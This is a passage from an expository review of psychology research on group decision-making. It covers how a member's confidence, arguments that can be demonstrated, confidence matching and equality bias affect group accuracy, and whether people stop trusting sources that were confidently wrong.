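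Group members seem to have learned something rather than merely given in. Afterwards, students worked alone on two new puzzles. The answer to the first was "yes" and the answer to the second was "cannot be determined", so always answering "yes" wouldn't work. In the groups that had reached the right answer, 31 of the 55 members solved both. Since 19 of the 55 had understood the original puzzle from the start, at least 12 of the other 36 must have learned the reasoning from their colleagues. The rest may have understood the argument and then forgotten it, or may have gone along without following it.

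In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier varied whether members of large groups could discuss a reasoning problem or only show one another their answers. The problem's counterintuitive solution spread with discussion, but little or not at all without it. This is good evidence that discussion helped the solution spread in a way that seeing a neighbour's answer could not.

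Ten-year-olds did nearly as well as the Swiss students on two of the three arithmetic problems in the fourth experiment. One asked how long four birds would take to circle a mountain if three birds take 30 minutes (still 30 minutes). The other asked how many books are on a shelf if one book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right (76, because adding 33 and 44 counts that book twice). In 12 cases across these two problems, someone in the group was right but was not the most confident member. The group reached the right answer in 11 of them.

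Adding the four student groups brings the total to 15 out of 16. The numbers are small, but they are hard to explain if groups simply follow their most confident member.

### The stamp collector

The third arithmetic problem produced a different result:

*A collector buys a stamp for €60 and sells it for €70. He buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much does he make?*

He makes €20, because he spends €140 and receives €160. Many people say €10 because buying back for €80 what he just sold for €70 feels like losing €10.

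Only 8 of the 13 groups with a member who had solved this problem ended with the right answer. In seven of those 13 groups, the member who was right was not the most confident, and only four of the seven succeeded. Some of the confident children talked their groups into the wrong answer. Johnson and Torcivia found the same pattern with pairs of adults in 1967, so we can't attribute it to the children's age.

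A child who adds up what the collector spent and received may get the correct total without being able to say what is wrong with the other calculation. The others then have two calculations that both look sensible, so the result may not show that confidence matters on intellective tasks in general. Trouche and colleagues think that many people treat buying the stamp back as a loss rather than as the start of a new transaction. In a study they cite, 46% of undergraduates gave the wrong answer when the dealer traded the same object twice, compared with 12% when the dealer traded two different objects.

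We don't yet know whether this fully explains the groups' failures, because none of these experiments tested whether teaching the correct members to explain the mistake would have helped. But it shows how much can depend on the last condition for demonstrability, that the person who is right can demonstrate the answer. On the stamp problem, this may take both an argument for €20 and an argument against €10.

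### Why the experiments seem to conflict

The stamp problem explains some cases in which a confident mistake prevails. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice problems explain others. A lucky guesser is likely to be unsure and has no argument to offer. When a more confident colleague prevails, the case is recorded as a correct member losing to a confident one, although the group never heard the correct answer demonstrated.

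People can quite often choose the right answer without being able to justify it. In the second experiment by Trouche and colleagues, 28 people ended up choosing the correct answer, "yes", before they saw any argument, but nine of them, about a third, couldn't give a valid reason for it. An ordinary multiple-choice study would have counted all 28 as correct. Trouche and colleagues counted only the 19 who had understood the puzzle, which gave argument a fairer test than earlier studies had and also made truth more likely to win.

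Lucky guesses can explain the silent members in Aramovich and Larson's groups only if all of them were guessing, which seems unlikely. Trouche and colleagues may have made silence less common by asking people to write out and rate their reasons before they met, so that they arrived with an argument ready. In an ordinary meeting, a doubtful member has to work out her case while other people are talking.

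Another explanation is that confidence may track accuracy better when answers can be demonstrated. On easy mathematics problems, for example, people often know whether they have found the correct answer. If confident members are usually right, they will tend to have better arguments, and their confidence will predict their influence even if the group is persuaded by the arguments. On a judgmental task where confidence is unrelated to accuracy, confident members won't tend to have better arguments, so confidence can predict influence less well even if listeners rely on it more.

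Trick problems help separate confidence from accuracy because they break the link between the two. In the third experiment, students who solved the Linda puzzle rated their confidence at 74% on average, compared with 63% for those who did not, but so few solved it that the difference could have been chance. In the online experiment, about a third of the people who were wrong chose the highest point on the confidence scale, described as being as confident as they were of anything. A group that relied on confidence would have had little basis for telling them apart from the people who were right.

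I expect the explanation based on accuracy to fit easy mathematics better than trick puzzles, but it doesn't account for everything Zarnoth and Sniezek found.

In one study, confidence predicted influence even after the researchers accounted for who was right. Some of this effect may come from how well people explained their answers, since two members can both be right but differ in how well they understand why. But some of it is probably the confidence heuristic, used on problems where the group could have checked the answer but didn't.

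Researchers also disagree about what counts as intellective. Wesson used general-knowledge questions as her intellective task, while Koriat said that his general-knowledge questions were not intellective. If nobody can look up whether Hamburg is west of Casablanca, a member who knows the answer can't demonstrate it by insisting, so these questions are judgmental in the sense used here. A comparison that classifies them as intellective will show that confidence matters a great deal on intellective tasks, but only because of how it classifies these questions.

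### Influence, accuracy and harm

How much a group follows its confident members is a different question from how often those members are right, and the harm depends on both. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question:

chance that the surer person misleads the pair = chance that the surer person is wrong × chance that the pair follows the surer person when that person is wrong

The invented figures below show how confidence can have more influence on one task and do more harm on another.

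| When two partners disagree | Arithmetic | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| The surer partner is right | 80% | 50% |
| The pair follows the surer partner when that partner is right | 95% | 65% |
| The pair follows the surer partner when that partner is wrong | 50% | 65% |
| The pair follows the surer partner overall | 86% | 65% |
| The surer partner misleads the pair | 10% | 33% |
| The pair ends up right | 86% | 50% |

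The surer partner has more influence in arithmetic, as we would expect from Zarnoth and Sniezek. But the forecasting pairs are misled more than three times as often as the arithmetic pairs, because the surer partner is wrong more often and the other partner is less able to prove it. Discussion leaves the forecasting pairs no better off than tossing a coin would.

Real discussions of judgmental questions can do better or worse than this. Koriat chose some questions that most people get right and others that most people get wrong. Across all of them, pairs were about as accurate as their members had been alone. Pairs got 57% of the line questions and 66% of the geography questions correct, compared with 58% and 64% for members alone. But discussion made people more accurate on the questions that most people get right and less accurate on those that most people get wrong.

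Discussion also made them more confident on both. When pairs chose the wrong line on a misleading trial, their average confidence rose from 72% before the discussion to 80% after it. An outsider who saw a pair become more confident after talking would have had more reason to trust them, even though their answer was wrong.

When the partners disagreed about the lines, they talked for 73 seconds on average, comparing how sure they were and also pointing to features on the screen. One person argued that a line was longer because it had more segments. The other person could check the count, but that wouldn't demonstrate the answer, because a line with more segments can still be shorter. The pair could have settled the matter with an opisometer, a small wheel for measuring curved lines, but they didn't have one. Without it, they could give plausible reasons for the wrong answer as easily as for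 the right one.

Koriat compared real pairs with a rule that always takes the more confident partner's answer. Discussion moved accuracy in the same direction as the rule did, but further, so the harm in his experiments can't all be due to confidence. Persuasive but mistaken arguments may have caused some of it. Such arguments may also have played a part in Levin and Druyan's 1993 experiments, where groups of children did worse after discussing a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. Trouche and colleagues point out that the children hadn't learned this distinction, and that those who gave the wrong answer may have had the more sensible reasons.

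Discussion can also help when nobody can prove an answer. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), people estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest building and the percentage of American deaths due to heart attacks, and became more accurate after discussing their estimates online. Koriat's experiments deliberately included many misleading questions, so they probably make discussion look more harmful than it usually is. Numerical estimates also leave more room for compromise. If one person guesses too high and another too low, they can improve by settling on a number in between, which isn't possible when the only choices are "true" and "false".

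On judgmental tasks, a more confident tone isn't always more persuasive. Wesson describes a 1971 experiment by London, McSeveney and Tropper in which people judged a legal case after reading an argument expressed with high, medium or low confidence. The medium version persuaded them most. The experiment used only women and one case, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Wesson also describes a later study by Zarnoth and Sniezek, in which a highly confident speaker was more persuasive when the argument was strong, but a less confident one was more persuasive when it was weak. But she also cites two studies in which confident witnesses influenced jurors even though the evidence did not support what they said.

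### What remains of the claim about judgmental tasks

The influence of confidence depends on how hard the question is, whether the more confident person also has better reasons, how the group treats its unsure members and how researchers count agreement. This evidence contradicts the claim that confidence always has more influence on judgmental tasks.

The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that groups are less able to correct a confident member's mistake through argument when the answer cannot be demonstrated. On the Linda puzzle and the two easier problems for children, groups reached the right answer in 15 of the 16 cases where the member who had it was not the most confident. In the disagreements Koriat studied, the less confident partner prevailed only 35% to 42% of the time. If that also held when the less confident partner was right, they lost more often than not.

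This comparison is rough. Koriat studied pairs of adults, while Trouche and colleagues studied larger groups, some with more than one correct member, and many of their participants were children. Trouche and colleagues also picked problems that suited argument. But we would expect a difference this large if demonstration protects groups from confident mistakes. The stamp problem, where the correct answer was harder to defend, falls in between, with four successes out of seven.

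Wesson describes a 1993 experiment by Paese and Kinnaly in which participants answered two-option questions, then could revise their answers after seeing only another person's answers and stated confidence. When that person was usually right, participants gained more if the stated confidence was well calibrated than if it was too low. When that person was often wrong, participants did better if the confidence was well calibrated than if it was too high. People can therefore pass up a good answer because its source sounds too doubtful, or accept a bad one because its source sounds too sure.

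## How well does confidence track accuracy when the answer cannot be shown?

On ordinary questions, people tend to be surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, so two people of similar ability can do better by following whoever is surer. On questions that mislead most people, the surer person is more likely to be wrong. Confidence is also a poor guide when group members differ in ability but sound equally sure, and working together tends to make them sound more similar in confidence.

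### When sharing confidence helps

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) gave pairs of people a visual task. Each partner saw two displays of six striped patches for 85 milliseconds each, and had to say which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. The partners answered separately, and if they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer. The displays had gone by then, so neither partner could prove to the other which answer was right.

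The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, which is how sharply their choices improve as the odd patch becomes easier to see. They also calculated how sensitive a pair could be, depending on what the partners told each other. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the partners' sensitivities, sharing confidence gives the pair a sensitivity of at most (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2. Dividing by √2 accounts for the partners' errors, which add up along with what they saw.

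| What the partners share | Formula | Sensitivities 1 and 0.8 | Sensitivities 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their choices, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Their choices, and who is usually better | the larger of the two | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Their confidence on each trial | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| What each saw, and how reliable it is | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

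On a target that the stronger partner alone would get right 84% of the time, a pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 would be right about 90% of the time. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, the pair would be right about 82% of the time, so the stronger partner would do better to ignore the weaker one. Pairing improves on the stronger partner's accuracy only when the weaker partner has more than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity.

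The results fitted the formula for sharing confidence. In the first experiment, 15 pairs of fairly similar partners did better than their better member. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's screen on some trials. On those trials, pairs no longer reliably did better than their better member, and most pairs in which one partner had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity did worse than the better partner alone.

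Two further experiments tested whether the partners needed to talk and whether they needed to learn the correct answers. Pairs who learned the correct answer after every trial, but could tell each other only their choices, did no better than their better member. Pairs who could talk but never learned the answers still outperformed their better member. This is encouraging for questions whose answers are never revealed, although each experiment had only 11 to 15 pairs.

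### Why a weak partner can do harm

In the earlier inflation example, following the surer of two well-calibrated people was the right policy. It fails for unequal pairs here because the same level of confidence means something different from each partner. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, which applies the same model, explains that each partner shares how strong their impression was relative to their own usual error. Someone who sees poorly still fairly often gets an impression that is strong by their own standards, by chance.

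Suppose each partner sounds sure whenever an impression exceeds one standard deviation of their own error. The better partner, on a target they get right 84% of the time, sounds sure on 52% of trials and is right on 96% of those. A partner with a sensitivity of 0.3 sounds sure on 34% of trials and is right on only 71% of those, but the pair gives both partners' confident answers the same weight.

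If the weaker partner lowered their stated confidence to match their record, the pair would reach the 1.04 in the bottom row of the table. Even a weak partner would then help a little, because the pair would choose that partner's answer only when it was more likely to be right.

### Following the surer person without any discussion

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested whether pairs need to talk. He had 38 students do nearly the same visual task alone and rate their confidence in each answer. He then paired students of similar accuracy, for the analysis only, and took the more confident student's answer on each trial. He first rescaled the ratings so that nobody would prevail just by giving high numbers throughout, but the unscaled ratings produced the same pattern.

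The surer member's answers were right more often than the better member's in 18 of the 19 pairs. Koriat found a similar gain when other students compared the areas and populations of European countries. He then applied the same rule, taking the surer member's answer, to questions he had chosen so that many would mislead most people.

| Share of answers correct | Better member alone | Surer member's answers | Less sure member's answers |
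|---|---|---|---|
| Faint target | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Which country is larger | 78.4% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| Which country has more people | 79.7% | 82.0% | 77.1% |
| Longer line, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Longer line, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Larger shape, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Larger shape, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
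| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% | 26.5% |

Following the more confident member raised accuracy by a small but consistent two to five percentage points where most people were right. Adding a third person to each pair raised accuracy on the faint target by another two points, to 71.9%. The gains were larger for pairs whose members agreed less often, which makes sense because a second person who always gives the same answer can't improve on the first person's accuracy.

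When most people were wrong on the line and shape tasks, the surer member's answers were less accurate than even the worse member's, and a group would have done best to follow whoever was less sure. On general knowledge questions where most people were wrong, following the surer member lowered accuracy by an amount small enough to be chance. Koriat gives the example of two people deciding on a capital city. The surer person is more likely to be right when choosing between Oslo and Copenhagen for Norway, but more likely to be wrong when choosing between Canberra and Sydney for Australia.

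Koriat matched the members of each pair, so the simulation leaves out differences in ability. *Does interaction matter?* compared the same rule, following the more confident partner, with real conversation. The rule was as accurate as conversation when partners were nearly equal in reliability, but less accurate when they were unequal, because people who talked could take some account of how credible each other's confidence was.

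### Why confidence follows the popular answer

Koriat calls the pattern behind these results the consensuality principle. People's confidence in an answer rises with the share of other people who choose it, whether or not the answer is correct. The participants answered alone, without knowing the others' answers, so this isn't conformity.

One of the geography questions that Koriat later gave to real pairs was whether Lima is west of Miami. Lima is slightly further east, because most of South America lies east of Florida. It can seem further west because Lima is on the west coast of its continent, Miami is on the east coast of its own, and many people picture South America directly below North America.

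Koriat suggests that people answer such questions by thinking of a few considerations, and that their confidence depends on how well those considerations agree. People with similar experience draw on much the same considerations. If most of these favour one answer, most people will choose it, and they will tend to be confident because the considerations they thought of mostly agree.

Suppose each person thinks of three considerations, each with an independent 70% chance of favouring the popular answer. People choose the answer that most of their considerations favour, and feel sure only if all three agree. All three favour the popular answer for 34.3% of people (0.7³) and the unpopular answer for 2.7% (0.3³). So 37% of people feel sure, and about 93% of those who feel sure have chosen the popular answer.

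| | Popular answer is right | Popular answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that are right | 78% | 22% |
| Share of sure answers that are right | 93% | 7% |
| Share of unsure answers that are right | 70% | 30% |
| Share of right answers given with certainty | 44% | 12.5% |
| Share of wrong answers given with certainty | 12.5% | 44% |

People in the right-hand column reason exactly as those in the left-hand column do, and they feel sure equally often. The likelihood ratio introduced earlier, which measures how much a confident tone should count, is 3.5 when the popular answer is right. When the popular answer is wrong, it is the inverse, about 0.29, so hearing that somebody is sure should make a listener trust the answer less. But a listener usually can't tell whether the popular answer is right.

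Agreement doesn't protect people from error either. If two such people answer a misleading question separately and give the same answer, there is a 93% chance both are wrong. Yet agreement makes people more confident. When partners in Koriat's experiment with real pairs had both chosen the same line, they talked for about six seconds on average, and their confidence rose from 75% to 83%.

Talking also seemed to strengthen the existing correlation between confidence and accuracy, whether it was positive or negative. On lines that most people judged correctly, the correlation was 0.27 for individuals and 0.47 for pairs who had talked. On lines that most people judged wrongly, it was −0.13 for individuals and −0.29 for pairs. Discussion can therefore make confidence more informative on some questions and more misleading on others.

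### How often questions mislead

Commenting on these results in remarks that The Psychologist reported, Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist at the University of Basel, asked whether we can sort problems into those that mislead a crowd and those that don't. He also asked whether we can recognise in advance which kind we are facing, so that we know whether to follow the most confident person or the least confident one. If we can't, knowing that the rule sometimes reverses is of little use to a group that has to decide now.

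A group can estimate how common misleading questions are, but this depends on how the questions were chosen. For the comparisons of European countries, Koriat paired the countries at random. On 78 of the 87 area questions that at least one person got wrong, the people who were right were more confident on average than those who were wrong. On the other nine, the people who were wrong were more confident. For population, the figures were 72 and 8. Confidence therefore favored the wrong answer on about one in ten of these questions.

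For the lines and shapes, he chose pairs he expected to mislead people. On 8 of the 40 line pairs and 16 of the 40 shape pairs, most people were wrong. These proportions reflect his choice of pairs, not how often people misjudge lines and shapes in everyday life.

In the example with three considerations, the link between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on how many questions are misleading. If none are, 93% of sure answers are right. If one in five is misleading, this falls to 76%, compared with 62% of unsure answers. If half are misleading, sure and unsure answers are equally likely to be right, so a listener learns nothing from confidence. A study that uses many misleading questions will therefore find a weaker link, even if its participants are no worse at judging their own answers.

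Random questions aren't necessarily the right standard for real groups. Committees rarely meet to settle questions that everybody finds obvious, and the questions they do consider may include a higher proportion of misleading ones than a random sample would.

### How strong the link is on different tasks

We can measure how well confidence tracks accuracy by checking whether a person was surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. We can also take only the questions on which two people disagreed and check whether the right answers came with more confidence. A group needs the second measure to choose between its members.

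The table gives both for Koriat's tasks, as a statistic called gamma. A gamma of 0 means that confidence is unrelated to accuracy, and a gamma of 1 means that every right answer came with more confidence than every wrong one. The percentages in brackets show how often a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, leaving out ties, with 50% being chance.

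| Task | One person's answers | Answers on which two people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Faint target | 0.38 (69%) | 0.16 (58%) |
| Areas of countries | 0.43 (72%) | 0.24 (62%) |
| Populations of countries | 0.45 (73%) | 0.20 (60%) |
| Lines and shapes, most people right | 0.35 (68%) | 0.18 (59%) |
| Lines and shapes, most people wrong | −0.27 (37%) | −0.28 (36%) |

Confidence tracks accuracy moderately well within one person's answers to ordinary questions. The link is weak for the ordinary questions in the right-hand column, where a right answer came with more confidence only about six times in ten. This is partly because the column leaves out questions on which both people gave the same answer, including the easy ones that people get right and know they get right.

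Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, gave 210 participants three general knowledge tests of ten questions each. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy within one person's answers was 0.27, 0.32 or 0.44, depending on the test. These are ordinary correlations, so we can't compare them directly with the gammas above. With so few questions, and rather unreliable measures of accuracy, small differences between these figures may not mean much.

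People in the same studies were sometimes underconfident. In Blanchard and colleagues' tests, participants answering alone got 72% to 78% of the questions right, depending on the group, while their confidence averaged 64% to 72%. In Koriat's experiments with real pairs, individuals were slightly underconfident about the lines that most people judged correctly. But on the misleading lines their confidence averaged 72%, though only 33% of their answers were right, and on the misleading geography questions it averaged about 80%, though only 34% were right.

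How well confidence tracks accuracy varies just as widely for numerical estimates and forecasts. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) asked financial executives for a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell within the range only 36% of the time. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that thousands of volunteers who predicted political events were overconfident by only about three percentage points.

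Several things could explain this difference. The volunteers knew that the organisers would score their forecasts, and some had received training. They also gave probabilities for specific events, whereas the executives gave ranges, a format in which people tend to be more overconfident. Both results concern calibration, so they don't show whether the surest person in a meeting is likely to be the best forecaster there.

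Comparing people is harder still because some sound surer than others about everything. Koriat notes that people's average confidence is only weakly related to how much they know. So whether a member sounds surer than usual is often more informative than whether they sound surer than everyone else.

### When partners start to sound alike

People who work together partly deal with these differences by adjusting to each other. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bang and others had partners answer separately and then see each other's answers and confidence. The computer chose the more confident partner's answer as the joint decision. Over many trials, the partners' confidence ratings became more alike than those of people who worked in isolation, which psychologists call confidence matching.

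Matching confidence levels helps if the partners are about equally accurate. Suppose Rosa and Sam are equally accurate, but Rosa says she is 90% sure when her evidence is strong and 80% when it is weak, while Sam says 70% and 60%. A pair that follows the surer partner will always follow Rosa, even when her evidence is weak and Sam's is strong. If Rosa lowers her ratings by ten points and Sam raises his by ten, both will say 80% for strong evidence and 70% for weak, so the pair can tell whose evidence is better.

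Suppose Sam is much less accurate than Rosa, so his lower ratings were justified. After the same adjustment he sounds as sure as she does, and the pair follows him more often than it should. This problem hurt the unequal pairs on the visual task. Sam and Rosa can avoid it only if they know that they differ in ability, and they may have no way to find out without a record of who was right.

People may match a partner's stated confidence without changing how sure they privately feel. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* compared participants' stated confidence with how much further information they looked for, on the assumption that people look for less when they privately feel sure. When participants received no feedback about who was right, matching changed both measures. When they received feedback and had to follow a rule for joint decisions, they matched their partner's stated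 confidence but looked for as much information as before. Their stated confidence was then a worse guide to how sure they privately felt.

Matching can occur without numbers or a computer that enforces a rule. Blanchard and colleagues found it in pairs who talked about general-knowledge questions until they agreed, and also in pairs who saw each other's answers and ratings on a screen. Pairs who matched more also gained more in accuracy, but only among those who used the screen. Pairs who talked had other information, such as the reasons behind an answer.

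Partners may also adjust their confidence unequally. According to an earlier study that Blanchard and colleagues cite, the less confident partner tends to raise their confidence more than the more confident partner lowers theirs. This would leave pairs more confident overall but no more accurate, a pattern that several other studies of pairs have found.

### Giving everybody an equal say

Groups could compensate for matched confidence by giving more weight to their more able members. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, found that people have an "equality bias" and don't do this enough. Partners treat each other's opinions as almost equally good even when one partner is clearly better.

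*Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2015) describes a study that paired 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China. Each pair completed 256 trials of a visual task similar to the one described above. Partners answered separately and stated their confidence. If they disagreed, the computer randomly picked one of them to make the final decision after seeing both answers.

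The better partner was right in about 70% of disagreements, and the weaker one in the other 30%. Yet when the better partners had the final say, they chose the weaker partner's answer more than 40% of the time. When the weaker partners had it, they chose the better partner's answer only about half the time.

The better partners would have been right 70% of the time if they had always kept their own answer, but only 54% of the time if they had given way on 40% of disagreements at random. They presumably did better than 54%, because they could give way when they felt unsure and their partner sounded sure. The rates alone don't prove they gave way too often, since someone good at spotting their own mistakes may be right to give way often. The researchers therefore compared the weight people gave to their partner's opinion with the weight that would have served the pair best, and found that people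 stayed too close to equal weights.

The bias persisted when the researchers showed both partners a running record of their performance, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, and when they paid for correct decisions. So a track record may not be enough to correct for misleading confidence, because people may see it and still not act on it.

The bias appeared in all three countries, with no significant differences between them. But a study of men in three countries doing one visual task is too narrow to support Medical Xpress's claim that the bias is a universal human trait. We don't know why it happens. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that equal treatment may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for difficult decisions. If so, people may knowingly accept a slightly worse decision to get along, and better information about ability wouldn't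 change their minds.

### Finding out what members know

Making people look for relevant knowledge before they decide whom to follow can strengthen the link between confidence and accuracy. In the 2013 study *Separating the confident from the correct*, participants estimated quantities and rated their confidence, first alone and then either alone again or in a group. The researchers told some of them to search first for anything relevant they already knew.

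This instruction shifted influence over the group's estimate from the more confident members to the more accurate ones, and the groups made better estimates. It gave them no new facts, so they must have improved by making better use of what they already knew.

Suppose a group has to estimate the distance from Madrid to Paris. One member confidently says 2,000 kilometres, and another hesitantly says 1,000. If they compare only their confidence, the group will probably choose 2,000. But if the hesitant member remembers that the flight takes about two hours, and somebody else knows that airliners cruise at roughly 800 kilometres an hour, the group can use these facts to see that 2,000 is too high, even though nobody has demonstrated the exact distance.

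Blanchard and colleagues' results also suggest that sharing reasons helps. Accuracy rose by about five to nine percentage points when partners could only see each other's answers and confidence ratings, and by seven to ten when they talked. Talking was clearly better for pairs that included at least one habitually confident person, but pairs of habitually unsure people gained about as much from the ratings alone. The researchers used a different set of questions for each condition, which may account for some of these differences.

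In *Wise Teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied when discussion improves numerical estimates. More than 200 teams discussed quantities such as distances between places, the dates of historical events and stock prices. The participants nearly always expected discussion to help, but it improved some estimates and worsened others.

The difference was predicted by whether a team's more accurate members had been more confident than its less accurate ones before they talked. The researchers call this collective calibration, but in the terms used here it is closer to discrimination, because it concerns who is surer than whom. Suppose three members are all overconfident, with ratings of 95%, 85% and 75%. If the member at 95% has the best estimate and the member at 75% has the worst, the team is likely to gain from listening to its surest member. If the order is reversed, listening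 to that member will make the team's estimate worse.

The researchers observed how well confidence matched accuracy within each team but didn't control it, so something else about the better-matched teams may also have helped them. In practice, a team can't tell whether its most confident members are its most accurate on a particular question unless it already knows the correct answer.

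## Do people stop deferring to a source that is confidently wrong?

People trust a confident source less after they see it make mistakes, though many still partly follow its advice. If they never see the mistakes, they follow a wrong source about as readily as a right one.

Price and Stone's students, described earlier, preferred the overconfident adviser even though they could see how the stocks had done. If listeners generally behave like this, more confidence is always more persuasive, and a speaker loses nothing by claiming to be certain. The calibration hypothesis instead holds that listeners believe a confident stranger at first because they assume she is well calibrated, and turn against her if they find out that she isn't. Both views predict the same behaviour until listeners learn that the speaker was wrong, so researchers have to reveal a mistake to tell the two views apart.

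### Witnesses who get a detail wrong

Elizabeth Tenney and three co-authors tested this with courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which the key witness either was absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made a mistake, claiming that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students who read a version without the mistake found the sure witness more credible, while those who read about the mistake found the uncertain one more credible.

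Students were as likely to reach a guilty verdict after hearing an uncertain witness who made a mistake as after hearing a confident witness who made none. But with only about 12 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one, and found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible. The mistakes weren't about the accident, so participants seem to have used them to judge how well each witness's certainty matched their accuracy.

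It is reasonable to trust a speaker less after she has been confidently wrong. Suppose four speakers in five are careful, and are right 95% of the time when they sound sure, while the fifth is a bluffer who is right only half the time when she sounds sure. A stranger's confident claim then has an 86% chance of being right. If it turns out to be wrong, the chance that she is a bluffer rises from 20% to 71%, and her next confident claim has only a 63% chance of being right. If she had expressed doubt about the mistaken claim, the mistake would have given listeners no reason to suspect bluffing, and they could trust her next confident claim as much as before.

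After two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued in 2008 that whether people believe a witness depends on whether her own belief was justified. They concluded that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explains whom people believe.

Adults can discount a source that has been confidently wrong, but doing so takes some attention. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011) compared adults with children aged five and six. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes the design, in which two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One sounded confident both times, while the other sounded confident only when she was right. Both then confidently stated further facts. Adults believed the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy, but children, and adults who had to do a second task at the same time, believed the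 one who had always sounded confident. People in a meeting are often working out what to say next, so they may behave more like the distracted adults.

### Confidence that a speaker can deny

In three other studies, by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, overconfident people kept their status even after others saw clear evidence of how they had performed. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), who discuss these studies in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, suspected that the witnesses fared differently because of how they had expressed their confidence. The witnesses had stated it in words, whereas most of the group members had shown it through tone of voice and posture.

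In one experiment, 444 online participants chose a partner for a task that involved reading emotions from faces. Each pair's average score would set their chances of winning $50, so participants had a reason to choose well. Some read statements by two candidates. One was confident that he had done better than the vast majority in a practice round, and the other thought he had probably scored below average. The rest watched videos in which the candidates talked about their backgrounds. One stretched out his arms and spoke boldly, while the other looked down and spoke softly.

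Before seeing any scores, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident candidate. After they learned that both candidates had scored below average, support for the confident candidate fell to 40% among the readers but hardly changed among the viewers, at 67%. A repeat with 201 people and a different task produced much the same pattern.

The viewers noticed the poor score. On a six-point scale of how much they wanted each candidate as a partner, their rating of the confident man fell from 4.1 to 2.8. But their rating of the timid one also fell, from 3.1 to 2.5, so the confident man stayed ahead. The readers' rating of the cautious candidate stayed at 3.2, presumably because he had correctly predicted his poor result.

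Tenney and colleagues call this advantage plausible deniability. The man in the video never claimed to have done well, so his score didn't contradict anything he had said. Arguably, he wasn't shown to be overconfident about the task. In a later experiment, a confident manner became a liability when it was clearly tied to a claim that the results could disprove. A group that wants to hold its members accountable for their confidence therefore has to get them to attach it to a definite claim, for example by writing down "90% sure that inflation will be below 3%" before the figures come out.

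### When finding out costs something

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reconciled the two views by varying whether listeners could see the results. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and were told that an adviser had seen full-body ones. After each estimate, they saw the adviser's answer and stated confidence, and could revise their own answer.

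The advisers were fictional, so the researchers could set confidence and accuracy separately. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. Over five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always off by roughly 20 to 40 pounds.

In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the true weight after each photograph. They rated confident advisers as more credible than unsure ones when the advisers were right (an average of 4.0 versus 3.7) and less credible when the advisers were wrong (2.2 versus 2.8), as the calibration hypothesis predicts.

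Participants kept deferring to advisers who had been wrong, even confidently wrong. They estimated from five more photographs, with advice but without seeing the adviser's confidence or the results. People whose adviser had been wrong five times in a row still moved their estimates 54% of the way towards the advice, compared with 84% for people whose adviser had been right. Some deference was sensible, since they believed that the adviser had a better photograph. People thought less of a wrong adviser who had been sure than of one who had been unsure, but they moved about as far towards the advice of either, with no clear sign of an extra penalty for misplaced confidence.

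The second experiment had 377 participants and used only the first five photographs. One group saw the adviser's results for free, another never saw them, and a third could buy them for one lottery ticket per photograph, half the most anyone could earn on it. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice.

| Access to results | Sure adviser | Unsure adviser | Right adviser | Wrong adviser |
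|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | 82% | 53% |
| None | 93% | 60% | 77% | 79% |
| For sale, and bought | 67% | 68% | 91% | 50% |
| For sale, not bought | 83% | 42% | 58% | 75% |

When people could see the results for free, accuracy made a clear difference, while the difference due to confidence was small enough to be chance. When they couldn't see the results, they relied on confidence and couldn't distinguish right advisers from wrong ones. They rated a confident and accurate adviser less credible without the results than with them (3.5 against 4.4), but followed the advice about as closely (89% against 84%).

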